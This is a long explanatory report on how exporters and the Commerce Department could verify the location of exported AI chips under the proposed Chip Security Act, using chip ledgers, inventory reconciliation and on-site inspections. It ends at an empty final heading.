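# On-site inventories and company certifications as ways to verify where exported AI chips are

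## What exporters must verify and which methods the law would accept

The United States has restricted exports of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) chips since October 2022. These processors are made for data centers, where companies run thousands of them together to train and operate AI models. A firm needs a license to send them to China or a number of other countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues these licenses and enforces the controls. The license governs where the chips may go. The Chip Security Act, which Congress is preparing to vote on as part of the annual defense bill, would require exporters to verify whether the chips stay there.

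The Act would accept several kinds of evidence, including some from electronic location signals. It would also accept two older methods that need no signal from the chip. In an on-site inventory, a visitor counts the chips in person. A certification is a signed statement by a company headquartered in the United States that it can account for its chips and has them under its control.

### What a license fixes

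A covered chip is an advanced AI chip, or a server containing such chips, that is subject to these export controls. Exporters identify one by its Export Control Classification Number, the code for its type of controlled good. Number 3A090 covers the chips themselves, and 4A090 covers the computers built around them. Numbers ending in ".z" cover goods that Commerce controls mainly for another reason, such as encryption, but that also meet the AI thresholds. The Act would exclude ordinary central processors, chips that mainly route network traffic, and anything that its maker neither designed nor markets for data centers, such as a graphics card sold for gaming.

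A license application names a place, a user and a use, and approval covers only that combination. Sending the chip on to another country is a re-export, and changing its user or use within the same country is an in-country transfer. Either can require new authorization. Diversion means moving a chip to an unauthorized place or user. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) notes that license applications carry no presumption of approval.

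The system also allows some exports to China under license. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes licensing records showing that by 11 May 2026 Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for buyers in China. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since halted shipments of the model concerned, the H200. A verifier therefore needs to know which chip it is and what its license allows, as well as whether it is in China.

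Use is the hardest of the three terms to check by inspecting hardware, because a Chinese developer can rent computing power on chips that never leave a licensed data center in a third country. An inventory of that data center would find no chips missing. The rules generally permitted such rentals for years, and Commerce moved to restrict them with an interim rule on 16 November 2026.

### How the seller loses sight of a chip

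American companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad, but factories outside the United States make them, so a chip can reach its user without ever entering the country. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), described the usual supply chain in an interview with Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. The designer often does not sell directly to the user. The chip may go first to a manufacturer that builds it into a server, then to a distributor and a reseller before it reaches the company that will run it. Each sale gives smugglers an opportunity to divert the chip. The designer knows its own customer well but knows less about that customer's buyers, and by the third sale it may have only paperwork that someone else filled in.

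*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes two main ways smugglers exploit the supply chain. In the first, shell companies buy fairly small lots from resellers in third countries and ship them on. In the second, smugglers set up a real cloud-computing company outside China, buy large quantities directly from server makers or chip designers, and re-export part of them. The second is harder for an inspector to detect because the company has a working data center with real servers. The inspector therefore has to count and identify the chips, not just confirm that the business exists.

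Feldgoise lists other ways BIS learns about diversion: trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' own disclosures, and end-use checks, which are BIS's checks on foreign buyers before it grants a license or after delivery. These methods do catch smugglers, as a run of federal indictments shows, but they share a small budget. CNAS put the bureau's budget in mid-2025 at $191 million, including about $55 million for export enforcement, and estimated that smugglers had probably made around $140 million in profit from just three cases reported in the press.

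### How many chips reach China

Nobody has counted them, so researchers extrapolate from the known cases. Their estimates depend heavily on what they assume about the rest.

CNAS estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Its researchers used a Monte Carlo simulation of the two routes described above, running the model many times with randomly chosen values for inputs such as the number of front companies and the size of their orders. They drew these values from plausible ranges, which they based on press reports where possible. At the middle estimate, smuggled chips provided about a tenth of the AI training computing power China acquired that year, with a range of 1 to 40 percent. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, later extended the CNAS estimate to 2025.

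*Diversion and resale* (2026), published in April by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, is the most detailed attempt to estimate how many AI chips have been smuggled into China. Its middle estimate is 660,000 "H100-equivalents" through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 processor, so a newer chip that does the work of two H100s counts as two. On that measure, smuggled chips would make up roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China.

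Epoch estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. It first added up every allegation of diverted or missing chips in indictments and investigative reporting from 2024 and 2025, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced that total because some allegations may be false and some of the chips may never have reached China, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling, which gave about 530,000. For the second estimate, it multiplied the number of Chinese gray-market sellers (between 38 and 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each handles in a year (between about 200 and 12,000), then added an allowance for buyers who don't use a middleman, which gave about 700,000. The published figure combines the two estimates, with more weight on the first.

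| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | – | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | – | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| Chips, both years | – | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) |
| H100-equivalents, both years | – | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

*Middle estimates with 90 percent intervals, as Epoch AI compiled them.*

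The three sets of figures are close, but they are not independent. Zakaria started from the CNAS number, and Epoch took much of its gray-market model from CNAS, so a mistake in the CNAS assumptions would affect all three. At the export end, the most important assumption is the detection rate, the share of diversion that comes to light. Epoch guessed that it is about a quarter, based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, with a range of 10 to 80 percent. If 100,000 smuggled chips have been found, the true total is 125,000 at a detection rate of 80 percent and a million at 10 percent. Epoch concedes that the evidence does not show which is closer to the truth.

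Two cases account for about nine-tenths of the computing power in Epoch's list of allegations, most of which courts have not yet tested. Epoch still considers it almost certain that the real total exceeds 300,000 H100-equivalents. That slightly overstates its own estimate, whose interval starts at 290,000, but the trade does seem large, and big buyers probably account for much of it.

Tavenner cites an estimate of over 450,000 chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025. This appears to be Epoch's count of physical chips, so it is in different units from the 660,000 figure. The physical count is the useful one for verification because an inspector in a server hall counts devices.

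### From location tracking to a choice of methods

The Chip Security Act began as a bill about location tracking. Senators introduced U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) on 8 May 2025. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced U.S. House's *Chip Security Act* (2025) a week later, and it had seven cosponsors from both parties. As introduced, the House bill gave Commerce 180 days to require that every covered chip be "outfitted with" location verification mechanisms before export. The Act uses the term "chip security mechanism" for any accepted way of verifying that a chip has not been diverted. The definition already mentioned physical security but gave no examples, and a reader could fairly have thought the bill covered only tracking.

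U.S. House's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a marked-up revision dated 15 July 2025, listed four kinds of mechanism: on-site audits or inventories, certifications by companies headquartered in the United States, ping-based location verification (estimating where a chip is from the time a signal takes to travel between it and trusted servers), and other methods that Commerce might approve. The revision also doubled the deadline to a year and replaced "outfitted with" with "secured by" so that the wording would fit audits, which can help secure a server but can't be installed in it. Later drafts have replaced the July wording but kept the four-part structure. By the end of August, Huizenga had also drafted an amendment, U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, to attach the Act to a larger bill.

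The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026 (Ripon Advance, *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*). Its chairman, Brian Mast, supported the Act on the grounds that a country that exports such chips needs confidence that the Chinese military will not get them (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026).

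The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills, interpreted the committee's version as allowing on-site audits, legal attestations or location trackers. It expected BIS to need ten more full-time staff, at a cost of $12 million through 2031, to write the rules, process applications, find unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. Those tasks don't include visiting data centers, so the office seems to expect someone other than BIS to pay for most of the work of counting the chips.

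### The four methods and what they must show

The most recent complete wording to work from is U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Huizenga offered to the defense bill at the end of June. Its list of mechanisms runs as follows:

- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the user's approved destination;
- periodic attestations (certifications, in the July 2025 draft) that all covered chips are accounted for, from a company headquartered in the United States, its subsidiary, or another entity that Commerce judges reliable, subject to a test of secure control over the chips;
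- ping-based location verification through a trusted server;
- other mechanisms, or combinations, that Commerce finds can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern.

The list joins the methods with "or", so one method can be enough. Commerce, not the exporter, chooses which methods apply, and it may require different ones in different regions and from different parties, depending on how it judges the risk. For example, it could accept certifications from a large American cloud company but require inspections, or both inspections and location signals, for a new reseller in a country that smugglers favor. "Periodic" is also undefined, which leaves the interval between checks to the regulations.

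The Act requires a mechanism that can reliably verify whether anyone has illegally diverted a chip "to destinations of concern", meaning countries under a United States arms embargo, including China, and any others that Commerce names. This is narrower than diversion in the ordinary sense. A company licensed to run servers in Malaysia may well break its license if it moves them to an unapproved warehouse in Thailand. But a mechanism that showed only that the servers were not in China could still satisfy the Act, unless Commerce had named Thailand or written a stricter rule. An on-site inventory at the approved address would do more than the Act requires here, because it would show that the servers were missing, regardless of where they had gone.

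Successive versions of the bill have loosened the duty to report. The May 2025 bill required a license holder to tell BIS promptly if it had credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, with the wrong user, or showing signs of tampering. The committee's March 2026 version, which *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes at length, called for a final rule that "includes" a requirement to report when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted. Under the June amendment, the final rule "may include" one. The two 2026 texts describe on-site audits identically, but the June amendment gives Commerce more discretion over how much verification to require. The committee's version called for verification "to the maximum extent practicable", while the amendment calls for it only so far as it is consistent with the recommendations in a report that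 Commerce must write first.

### Deadlines and limits

Under the June amendment, the time periods start on the day the Act becomes law. For illustration, the right-hand column below assumes that day is 20 December 2026.

| Time after enactment | What Commerce must do | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| At once | Begin assessing possible mechanisms and their costs | 20 December 2026 |
| 210 days | Report to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose | 18 July 2027 |
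| 270 days | Publish proposed regulations | 16 September 2027 |
| One year | Issue the final rule and require a mechanism for covered chips going to or moving within foreign countries | 20 December 2027 |
| Two years, then yearly for three more | Assess possible enhancements and report on them | 20 December 2028 for the first |

Commerce would then have up to two more years after an assessment to require any enhancement. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, notes that improved mechanisms might therefore arrive about four years after enactment, which he or she considers far too slow for AI. Rehman also says that these are deadlines and Commerce could move sooner. CNAS argued in 2025 that BIS could already use its licensing powers to make foreign chip owners prove periodically that their chips are not in China.

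The first round of rules must rely on techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment. This favors inventories and certifications, which need no new engineering. The requirement applies to chips that someone exports, re-exports or transfers, so on a plain reading it would not cover a server that went abroad before the rule and has not moved since. The law would separately let Commerce verify the ownership and location of any covered chip already exported and keep a record of where each one is and who uses it, though Rehman objects that the record is optional.

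The Act does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, physical changes to hardware to verify location, or any mechanism for chips inside the United States. Commerce could waive the requirements if it found that they unduly burdened American competitiveness, were inconsistent with national security, and left a problem with competing foreign chips that its existing powers had not solved. All three findings would be required, and Commerce would have to give Congress 30 days' notice with a quantitative justification. Breaking the Act's rules would count as a violation of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute behind American export controls, and carry the same penalties.

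### Where the bill stands

The Act is not yet law. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reports that the House passed its version of the defense bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July 2026. Democrats had blocked the Senate's version a week earlier in a dispute over the war in Iran. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* reports that by November the Senate's version contained the Chip Security Act and two other measures to restrict Chinese access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The Trump administration had commented on parts of the package without endorsing it. Lau and colleagues report that lawmakers were circulating revised wording that month, and that the leaders of both parties in the House supported putting chip restrictions in the final bill.

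On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include all three measures in the negotiated defense bill. He was the last lawmaker whose consent they needed, Maggie Eastland of Bloomberg reported on 4 December, citing people familiar with the talks. Her sources described the changes to the measures as minimal and expected the full text within days. As of 5 December there was no published final text and no record of a vote on it in either chamber. Both chambers still have to pass the bill and the President has to sign it. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, so enactment is likely, but in 2025 Nvidia, with White House backing, successfully lobbied to have a different chip measure removed from the annual defense bill.

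According to Eastland's summary, Commerce would require "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. This fits the earlier lists, which treat counting and tracking as alternatives, but the one-line summary doesn't show whether all four methods remain or whether the conditions on certification have changed. For now, an exporter can plan from the June amendment. When the final text appears, the exporter should first check whether it changes the certification clause or the "may" that leaves reporting to Commerce's discretion.

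## Keeping a ledger of every exported chip

An inspector who counts 10,112 chips in a data center learns little without knowing how many chips should be there, and which ones. That information comes from a chip ledger, which records each chip's identity, owner, location and status. The inspector should have a copy dated before the visit, because an operator who can edit the ledger afterwards can make it match any count.

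Location signals depend on the same record, because a signal can place a chip near Singapore, but only the record can show whether the chip's license allows it to be there. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues for combining signals with a central chip registry. The paperwork matters most before a data center puts the chips to use because, as Avellar (2026) points out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, signals reveal little while chips are being shipped or stored.

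The Chip Security Act would accept a company's certification that its covered chips are "accounted for", but the June 2026 amendment from the U.S. House does not define the phrase. A workable definition must require that, for every serial number the ledger places at a site, either someone has seen the chip there or a document from a party other than the operator shows where it went. Under that definition, a chip that the operator has reported stolen is not accounted for, even if the report is honest.

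### What the ledger records

| Field | Contents | Why a check needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Serial numbers | Chip, board and server, each linked to the others | Technicians move chips between boards and boards between servers |
| Device key, if the chip has one | Public half of a cryptographic key pair tied to the chip | Allows device attestation, in which the chip proves its identity; harder to copy than a label |
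| Model and license | Product name, export classification, license number and conditions | Determines where the chip may be |
| Legal owner | Company with title to the chip | Shows a sale even when nothing moves |
| Operator | Company that runs the site | Identifies who can grant access and answer questions |
| User and use | Who runs work on the chip, and what kind | The license covers both |
| Site and rack | Street address, room, rack and position | Lets an inspector go straight to a chosen chip |
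| Status | Installed, spare, in transit, in repair, scrapped or lost | Explains why a chip is not in a rack |
| Dates | Date of each change | Separates late paperwork from missing chips |
| Last sighting | Who saw or scanned the chip, when and how | Shows how old the evidence is |

For the serial number, CNAS would require "the most tamper-resistant unique identifier present and inspectable on the device".

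The owner, operator and user of a chip can be three different companies. IAPS's 2023 report *AI Chip Smuggling into China* gives the example of OpenAI, which had exclusive use of thousands of Nvidia chips that Microsoft housed and probably owned. A ledger that lists only a "customer" would miss part of that arrangement.

The user column has mattered more since November 2026, when Commerce restricted the rental of computing power to Chinese companies. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), chips already installed abroad can need a new authorization if their use changes. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance" provided to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. A data center could reach it by signing a new customer, without moving any chips. An H100 rates at about 15,800 units, so about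 760 of them would be enough.

### The events that change it

The ledger entry begins at delivery, when the receiving site should scan each unit and compare the result with the server maker's packing list. If staff copy the list into the ledger instead, a theft in transit will look like a theft from the site or go unnoticed until the first count. When the unit is installed, staff add its rack position and update its status.

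Repairs cause the most entries. When a chip fails, the operator usually sends it back and receives a replacement with a different serial number, so the ledger needs an entry for each. The replacement may arrive first, temporarily leaving the site with an extra chip. Repair is also a good way to hide diversion, since someone can declare a working chip faulty and ship it out with proper paperwork. The ledger should therefore count the chip as part of the site's stock until the repair center confirms that it has received the chip with that serial number.

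Spare chips belong in a site's total even though they sit in a storeroom. Moving one into a rack changes its location and status but not the total.

A resale or a transfer within the country changes the owner, the user or the address, and may need authorization beforehand. The old holder can close its entry once the new holder confirms receipt of each chip. If the chips are scrapped, the holder can close the entry with a certificate from the company that destroyed them. The certificate has to list serial numbers, because one for "two pallets of electronic waste" doesn't show which chips were destroyed. The July 2025 draft from the U.S. House required a certifying company to show secure control over the chips and their operation. The June 2026 amendment adds repair and disposal, which suggests that its drafters saw both as ways for chips to disappear.

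A loss changes the status but should not reduce the expected stock. Otherwise an operator could balance its books by declaring chips lost.

### Reconciling the count

The reconciliation takes two sums:

Opening stock + receipts − documented removals = expected stock

Expected stock − counted stock = unexplained difference

A positive difference means chips are missing. A negative difference means the site holds chips the ledger does not list. This also needs explaining, because an operator could borrow chips from elsewhere for the day of the visit.

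The following example uses invented numbers. A licensed data center in Malaysia starts the year with 1,250 servers, each holding eight chips, and 160 spare chips. An inspector visits on 30 June.

| | Chips |
|---|---|
| Opening stock, 1 January | 10,160 |
| Receipts: 24 new servers | + 192 |
| Receipts: replacements for failed chips | + 210 |
| Removals: failed chips that the repair center confirms receiving | − 198 |
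| Removals: 16 servers moved under license to a second site, which confirms receiving them | − 128 |
| Removals: scrapped chips, with certificates listing serial numbers | − 12 |
| **Expected stock, 30 June** | **10,224** |
| Counted stock, including 152 spares | 10,112 |
| **Unexplained difference** | **112** |

If the inspector had counted only the racks and forgotten the storeroom, the shortage would have appeared to be 264.

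When the inspector compares serial numbers, 16 of the chips on site are not in the ledger. Only 10,096 of the expected chips are there, so 128 are missing. The earlier total of 112 was too low because the 16 unlisted chips were counted as expected ones. The inspector then asks the operator about the missing chips and the unlisted ones, and checks the answers with outsiders.

| Chips | What the inspector finds | Result |
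|---|---|---|
| 20 missing | A courier has them; the repair center confirms their arrival a week later | Innocent |
| 8 missing | One new server is still at the freight company's warehouse, where the inspector sees it; the site recorded it on the invoice date | Innocent |
| 10 missing, 10 unlisted | The repair center's records match each old chip to its replacement; the site never entered the exchanges | Innocent, but the ledger needs correcting |
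| 12 missing | The operator says it sent them for repair; the repair center has no record of them | Investigate |
| 48 missing | The operator says it lent six servers to a customer across town for a demonstration | Investigate, even if they come back |
| 30 missing | The operator has no explanation | Investigate |
| 6 unlisted | The chip designer's sales records show that it sold them to another company | Investigate |

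Of the 128 missing chips, 38 have innocent explanations and 90 do not. For each of the 38, the inspector saw the chip or an outside party had a record of it. The 12 "repairs" might be innocent too, but so far the only evidence is the operator's word.

The loaned servers may well be where the operator says, but moving them could have breached the license. The draft rule that CNAS proposes would count a temporary move for a demonstration as a change of location. Both companies need to explain the six unlisted chips. They may be a legitimate purchase that nobody recorded, or another data center may have lent them to improve the count.

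Ninety chips would be worth about $3.2 million at the $35,000 per H100 that IAPS assumed in 2023, though a manager might be tempted to write them off because they are less than 1 percent of the site's stock. Comparing one reconciliation with the next also helps, because late paperwork normally clears within weeks. If a group of chips is still listed as "in repair" at the third count, it is probably not being repaired.

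### What asset-management software adds

Most operators would use asset-management software to keep a ledger of 10,000 chips. Staff can scan a barcode when they move a part, and the software can query servers over the network and record the serial numbers they return. It can also flag duplicate serial numbers, and it usually logs who changed an entry and when. IAPS found that major chip vendors typically use product lifecycle management software, which tracks the sale and distribution of each product, so they should already hold much of the data that a registry would need.

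The software makes the records tidier and faster to search, but the operator still controls what goes into them. An employee can scan a sheet of printed barcodes instead of the chips. An administrator can change a status to "scrapped" or load old sighting dates from a spreadsheet. An automatic query returns whatever serial number the server's firmware holds, and someone with enough access may be able to alter that number. A server that smugglers have moved to another country can also keep answering queries through a network connection that makes it appear local.

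An inspector should therefore ask for the change log as well as the current list, and ask about any large batches of edits made shortly before the visit. It is more useful to compare the entries with records the operator could not have written, such as the designer's sales data and the repair center's receipts.

### Who should hold the ledger

The operator is the obvious candidate to keep the ledger, because only it knows which rack a chip is in and it is the first to know when one fails. But the operator is also the party under suspicion, and a cloud company fronting for smugglers could keep a ledger that appears flawless while selling some of its chips.

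A chip designer such as Nvidia knows every serial number it produced and who first bought each chip, and the operator cannot rewrite that record. The record is weaker after the first sale. Someone who had helped to place a large order for Nvidia chips told IAPS that the buyer's only later contact with the company was to replace broken chips. That may be changing, as The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that Nvidia will require certain cloud providers outside the United States to use its location-tracking technology. But a designer has a commercial reason not to scrutinize good customers too closely, and each designer would see only its own chips.

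BIS could combine the records of every designer and operator. It could then notice that two data centers claim the same serial number, or that a chip licensed for one company has turned up at another. It could also use its legal powers against anyone who refuses to supply data. It is less clear that BIS could run such a system. Avellar points to the bureau's small budget and outdated technology, and doubts that even the $450 million the administration has requested for 2027 would fully make up for these shortfalls. She favors methods in which companies do much of the work alongside BIS. Independent auditors might also do this work, though BIS has no system yet for accrediting them.

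The most practical arrangement is probably to divide the work. The operator would keep the daily ledger, the designer would keep a list of the chips it made and sold, and BIS or an auditor would receive a dated copy of the operator's ledger at fixed intervals. The operator could still lie, but it would have to lie consistently and in advance, without knowing which entries someone would later check.

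### Commerce's optional record

Under the June amendment, Commerce could still choose whether to keep a record of chips and their users, but it could demand information for that record from more people. The July 2025 draft covered only companies with an export license or other authorization, while the amendment covers anyone involved in a chip's design, manufacture, sale, physical security, oversight, distribution, export or licensed transfer. That would include resellers. The list doesn't name data center operators, but "physical security" and "oversight" seem to cover them.

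Rehman wants the record to be mandatory and argues that it would help with enforcement now and could later help verify an international treaty on AI. A complete record would also make smuggled chips easier to identify. If Commerce recorded only some exports, an unlisted chip in a data center might be smuggled or might be exempt from registration. But requiring a record does not ensure that anyone keeps it current. The Congressional Budget Office did not include running a register among the tasks for which it expected BIS to need extra staff.

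BIS will soon have part of such a record anyway. The November rule requires a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts shipments to companies headquartered in the United States, subject to reporting. Law firms differ on who must report. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the American recipient must report monthly, while Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the exporter, reexporter or transferor must report. A company on either side of such a sale should check the rule itself before assuming the other will file.

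### A registry or a notice of each transfer

In 2023 IAPS proposed a registry of advanced chips. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers the chips would send BIS their serial numbers and models, along with the end user and intended facilities. Officers could then visit a data center with a list of the chips that should be there. The government introduced a similar reporting rule for exports of high-performance computers in 1996 but no longer uses it.

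CNAS proposed a lighter version in 2025, modeled on an existing rule for thermal imaging cameras. The owner would notify BIS when changes of location or ownership involving a foreign place or company affected more than 100 items within three months. The notice, due by the end of the following month, would give each item's serial number, its new owner, the operator of its new location, the transfer dates, and whether anyone had declared it lost. CNAS believes BIS could introduce this under its existing powers and budget.

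The threshold spares small sellers some paperwork, but if an "item" is a server with eight chips, an owner could move 800 chips in a quarter without reporting it. Smugglers could also split larger orders among several shell companies to stay under the threshold. The draft excludes leases from its definition of an ownership change, so BIS would not learn of a new user who rented servers without moving them. Because notices cover only transfers, BIS would still need the operator's ledger to track repairs and scrapping.

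Chip owners may object to central monitoring under either plan. IAPS replies that businesses, not private individuals, own nearly all of these chips, and that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission already monitors some devices containing radioactive material through annual reports. This addresses concerns about personal privacy better than concerns about trade secrets. A complete register would show how much computing power each company has and where, which would interest competitors and foreign intelligence services. The June amendment requires Commerce to seek public comment on how companies should share information securely. Commerce must also explain how its rules would work in countries whose privacy or data-localization laws restrict what a data center can send abroad.

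The cost looks modest by comparison. In 2023, IAPS estimated that reporting would take about one full-time employee at each exporting company, and that a registry combined with random inspections would cost the government $10 million to $12 million a year, but there are many more chips abroad now. Some companies would need no license but would have to supply information on request. The Congressional Budget Office expects their data to be "readily available" and their total cost to stay below $214 million a year, the threshold at which it flags a mandate as expensive for the private sector.

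The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chipmakers including Nvidia, has called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says*, 2026). That objection is weaker against a ledger, because companies already track their stock and Commerce has collected similar reports before. False entries are a more serious problem. IAPS acknowledges that sellers might omit or misreport transfers, and that without random inspections they would have little reason to be accurate beyond wanting to obey the law.

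## Carrying out an on-site inventory

A false ledger entry can go unnoticed until someone visits the site. BIS already makes end-use checks abroad after delivery, called post-shipment verifications, in which an officer visits to find out whether the goods arrived and whether the buyer is using them as the license allows. Most of these checks involve goods that are much easier to inspect than a hall full of servers. An on-site inventory of covered chips is a larger version of this check, and an exporter or outside auditor could follow much the same steps.

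### Getting permission to enter

According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' report *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024), American law lets BIS inspect company records, issue subpoenas and carry out post-shipment verifications. These powers don't entitle an American officer to enter a building in Malaysia. BIS therefore notifies the foreign government, the company or both, and arranges the visit with the help of the American embassy. Some governments will be reluctant to allow such visits. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), which compares ten methods, warns that on-site inspections in particular may raise concerns about privacy and sovereignty.

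BIS has had trouble scheduling checks in China. In October 2022 it adopted a policy for dealing with delays in scheduling checks. The following year it put 31 parties in China on its Unverified List because it could not schedule timely checks on them. The list names foreign companies that BIS has been unable to confirm as legitimate. Kurland (2024), then a senior BIS enforcement official, gave the Senate the figure of 31. David Peters, who now runs export enforcement at BIS, has since told a House hearing that he had "not yet seen evidence" of long delays, Lokmat Times reports.

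Consent to an inspection is easier to get before the chips ship, while the buyer still needs something from the seller. A license condition or sales contract can require the buyer to admit inspectors, let them open servers and show them the ledger.

The Commerce Department considered making inspection a standard condition for some buyers. In early March 2026, Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) described draft regulations that would have required American permission for virtually all AI chip exports. According to 3DTested's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*, orders of up to 1,000 Nvidia GB300 chips would have received quick approval, but buyers planning medium-sized installations would have had to accept on-site inspections by American officials. A Reuters report carried by EMSNow, *US Commerce Department withdraws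 planned rule on AI chip exports*, adds that foreign companies wanting up to 100,000 chips would have needed assurances between governments. For 200,000 or more, the department considered requesting investment in American data centers or security guarantees.

Commerce withdrew the draft on 13 March, before it took effect, and an official called the discussions preliminary (Bloomberg Government, *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits*, 2026). In a 29 July letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that BIS had still not replaced the Biden administration's global chip rule (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). Commerce's November interim rule is narrower than the March draft because its new license requirement for chip shipments applies to five named countries.

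### Choosing the site and giving notice

BIS specialists search shipping records, license files and intelligence reports to choose which shipments to check. Export control officers, most of whom work from American embassies and consulates, then make the visits. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (May 2026) found that the specialists had no common method. One searched for transactions that were 12 months old, while another went back as far as five years. None carried out a risk assessment for the region they covered.

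A chip ledger would give inspectors a better starting point, because it would show where large numbers of chips are supposed to be and which sites have reported unusual losses or repairs. A visit can be useful even without a list of serial numbers. Avellar points out that an inspector who expects a very large number of chips and finds a building that could not hold them has good reason to suspect a violation.

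Inspectors can announce a visit or arrive without warning. An announced visit is easier to arrange with the host government and ensures that someone is there to unlock the racks, but it gives a dishonest operator time to borrow servers. One compromise is to announce the date and city but not the building, if the company has several, and never to reveal in advance which racks will be opened.

Before the visit, the company should send the license, the end-use statement, the list of serial numbers, a map of the racks and the records of each delivery. Avellar would also have the company send the names and credentials of the people who will accompany the inspectors, so that the inspectors can check on arrival that they are meeting the right people.

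### Fixing the ledger and freezing movements

The inspector needs to check the building against the ledger as it stood at a fixed time, such as 8 a.m. on 30 June for the hypothetical Malaysian data center. The operator hands over a copy of that version of the ledger, and both sides record any later changes on a separate sheet. Otherwise the operator can explain a missing server by saying that it left the building an hour earlier.

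An inspector can't assume that a ledger exists. Avellar notes that current recordkeeping rules don't cover inventory logs, and that BIS's own files show the total a company has received over time but not what it still has. Data Center Validated End Users, operators that BIS has approved in advance, are an exception because they must keep inventory logs and report to BIS twice a year. For other operators, the license or the contract would have to require a ledger.

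From the cut-off until the end of the count, nobody should move a covered chip into, out of or around the site without telling the inspector. The chips can keep running, because the freeze applies only to moving them. If one fails, a technician can remove it and leave it in a locked cage until the inspector has recorded it. Someone should watch the loading dock. If the company has another data center nearby, a second team should count that one at the same time, since a truck could carry the same servers from one building to the other overnight.

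### Counting

The inspector walks along the racks with the map and counts the servers, then counts those in the storeroom, the repair area and the loading bay. The inspector should not know the expected total, because people who know it tend to stop counting when they reach it. The inspector should also look for racks missing from the map.

Counting servers is fairly quick. The Malaysian site has about 1,250, and at one minute per server, one person could read every label in about 21 hours, or two people in a day and a half. Identifying all 10,000 chips would take far longer, so under Avellar's procedure, inspectors check the serial numbers of a random sample and compare the rest with the site's own rack records.

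She also advises inspectors to handle the equipment to check that it works and to look for signs of tampering on the labels. A 2026 federal indictment alleges that smugglers showed inspectors dummy servers with copied serial numbers.

### Identifying the chips

An inspector can identify a chip by reading a label, opening the server, or using device attestation. The times below are rough assumptions for one person at a site with 1,250 servers.

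| Method | What it proves | Time | Effect on operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the server's label | A label with the right number is on the case | 21 hours, at a minute per server | Almost none |
| Opening the server | The right number of parts, with the right labels, is inside | 625 hours, at 30 minutes per server | Each server must stop work |
| Device attestation | Chips holding the expected keys have answered | A few hours if the software is already in place; possibly days if not | Small on a server that is already running |

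A label on a server's case is weak evidence that the chips are inside, since anyone can print a label and the case may be empty. Opening the server rules out an empty case, but technicians first have to shut it down and slide it out of the rack. Even then, large metal heat sinks usually cover the chips, so the inspector may see only another label. A careful counterfeiter could still fill the case with broken or cheaper parts.

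In device attestation, the inspector's computer sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a private key that should never leave the hardware, and the inspector checks the signature against the public key in the ledger. An earlier signature can't be reused, because the number is different each time. Faking a signature would require extracting the key from a real chip.

An attestation signature shows that a chip responded but not where it was, so a server in Malaysia could forward the inspector's request over the network to a chip in China. The inspector can prevent this by unplugging the server's network cables, connecting a laptop directly and repeating the request. If eight different chips still respond, they are almost certainly in that server.

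Avellar suggests screening chips by serial number first and then using attestation to confirm the results, because attestation takes more time and resources. On a large site that already has the software, the operator could instead run attestation on every server over the network, and the inspector could repeat it on a random sample with the cables unplugged. Opening servers would then be necessary only where a chip did not respond or had no key.

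### Warehouses and air-gapped sites

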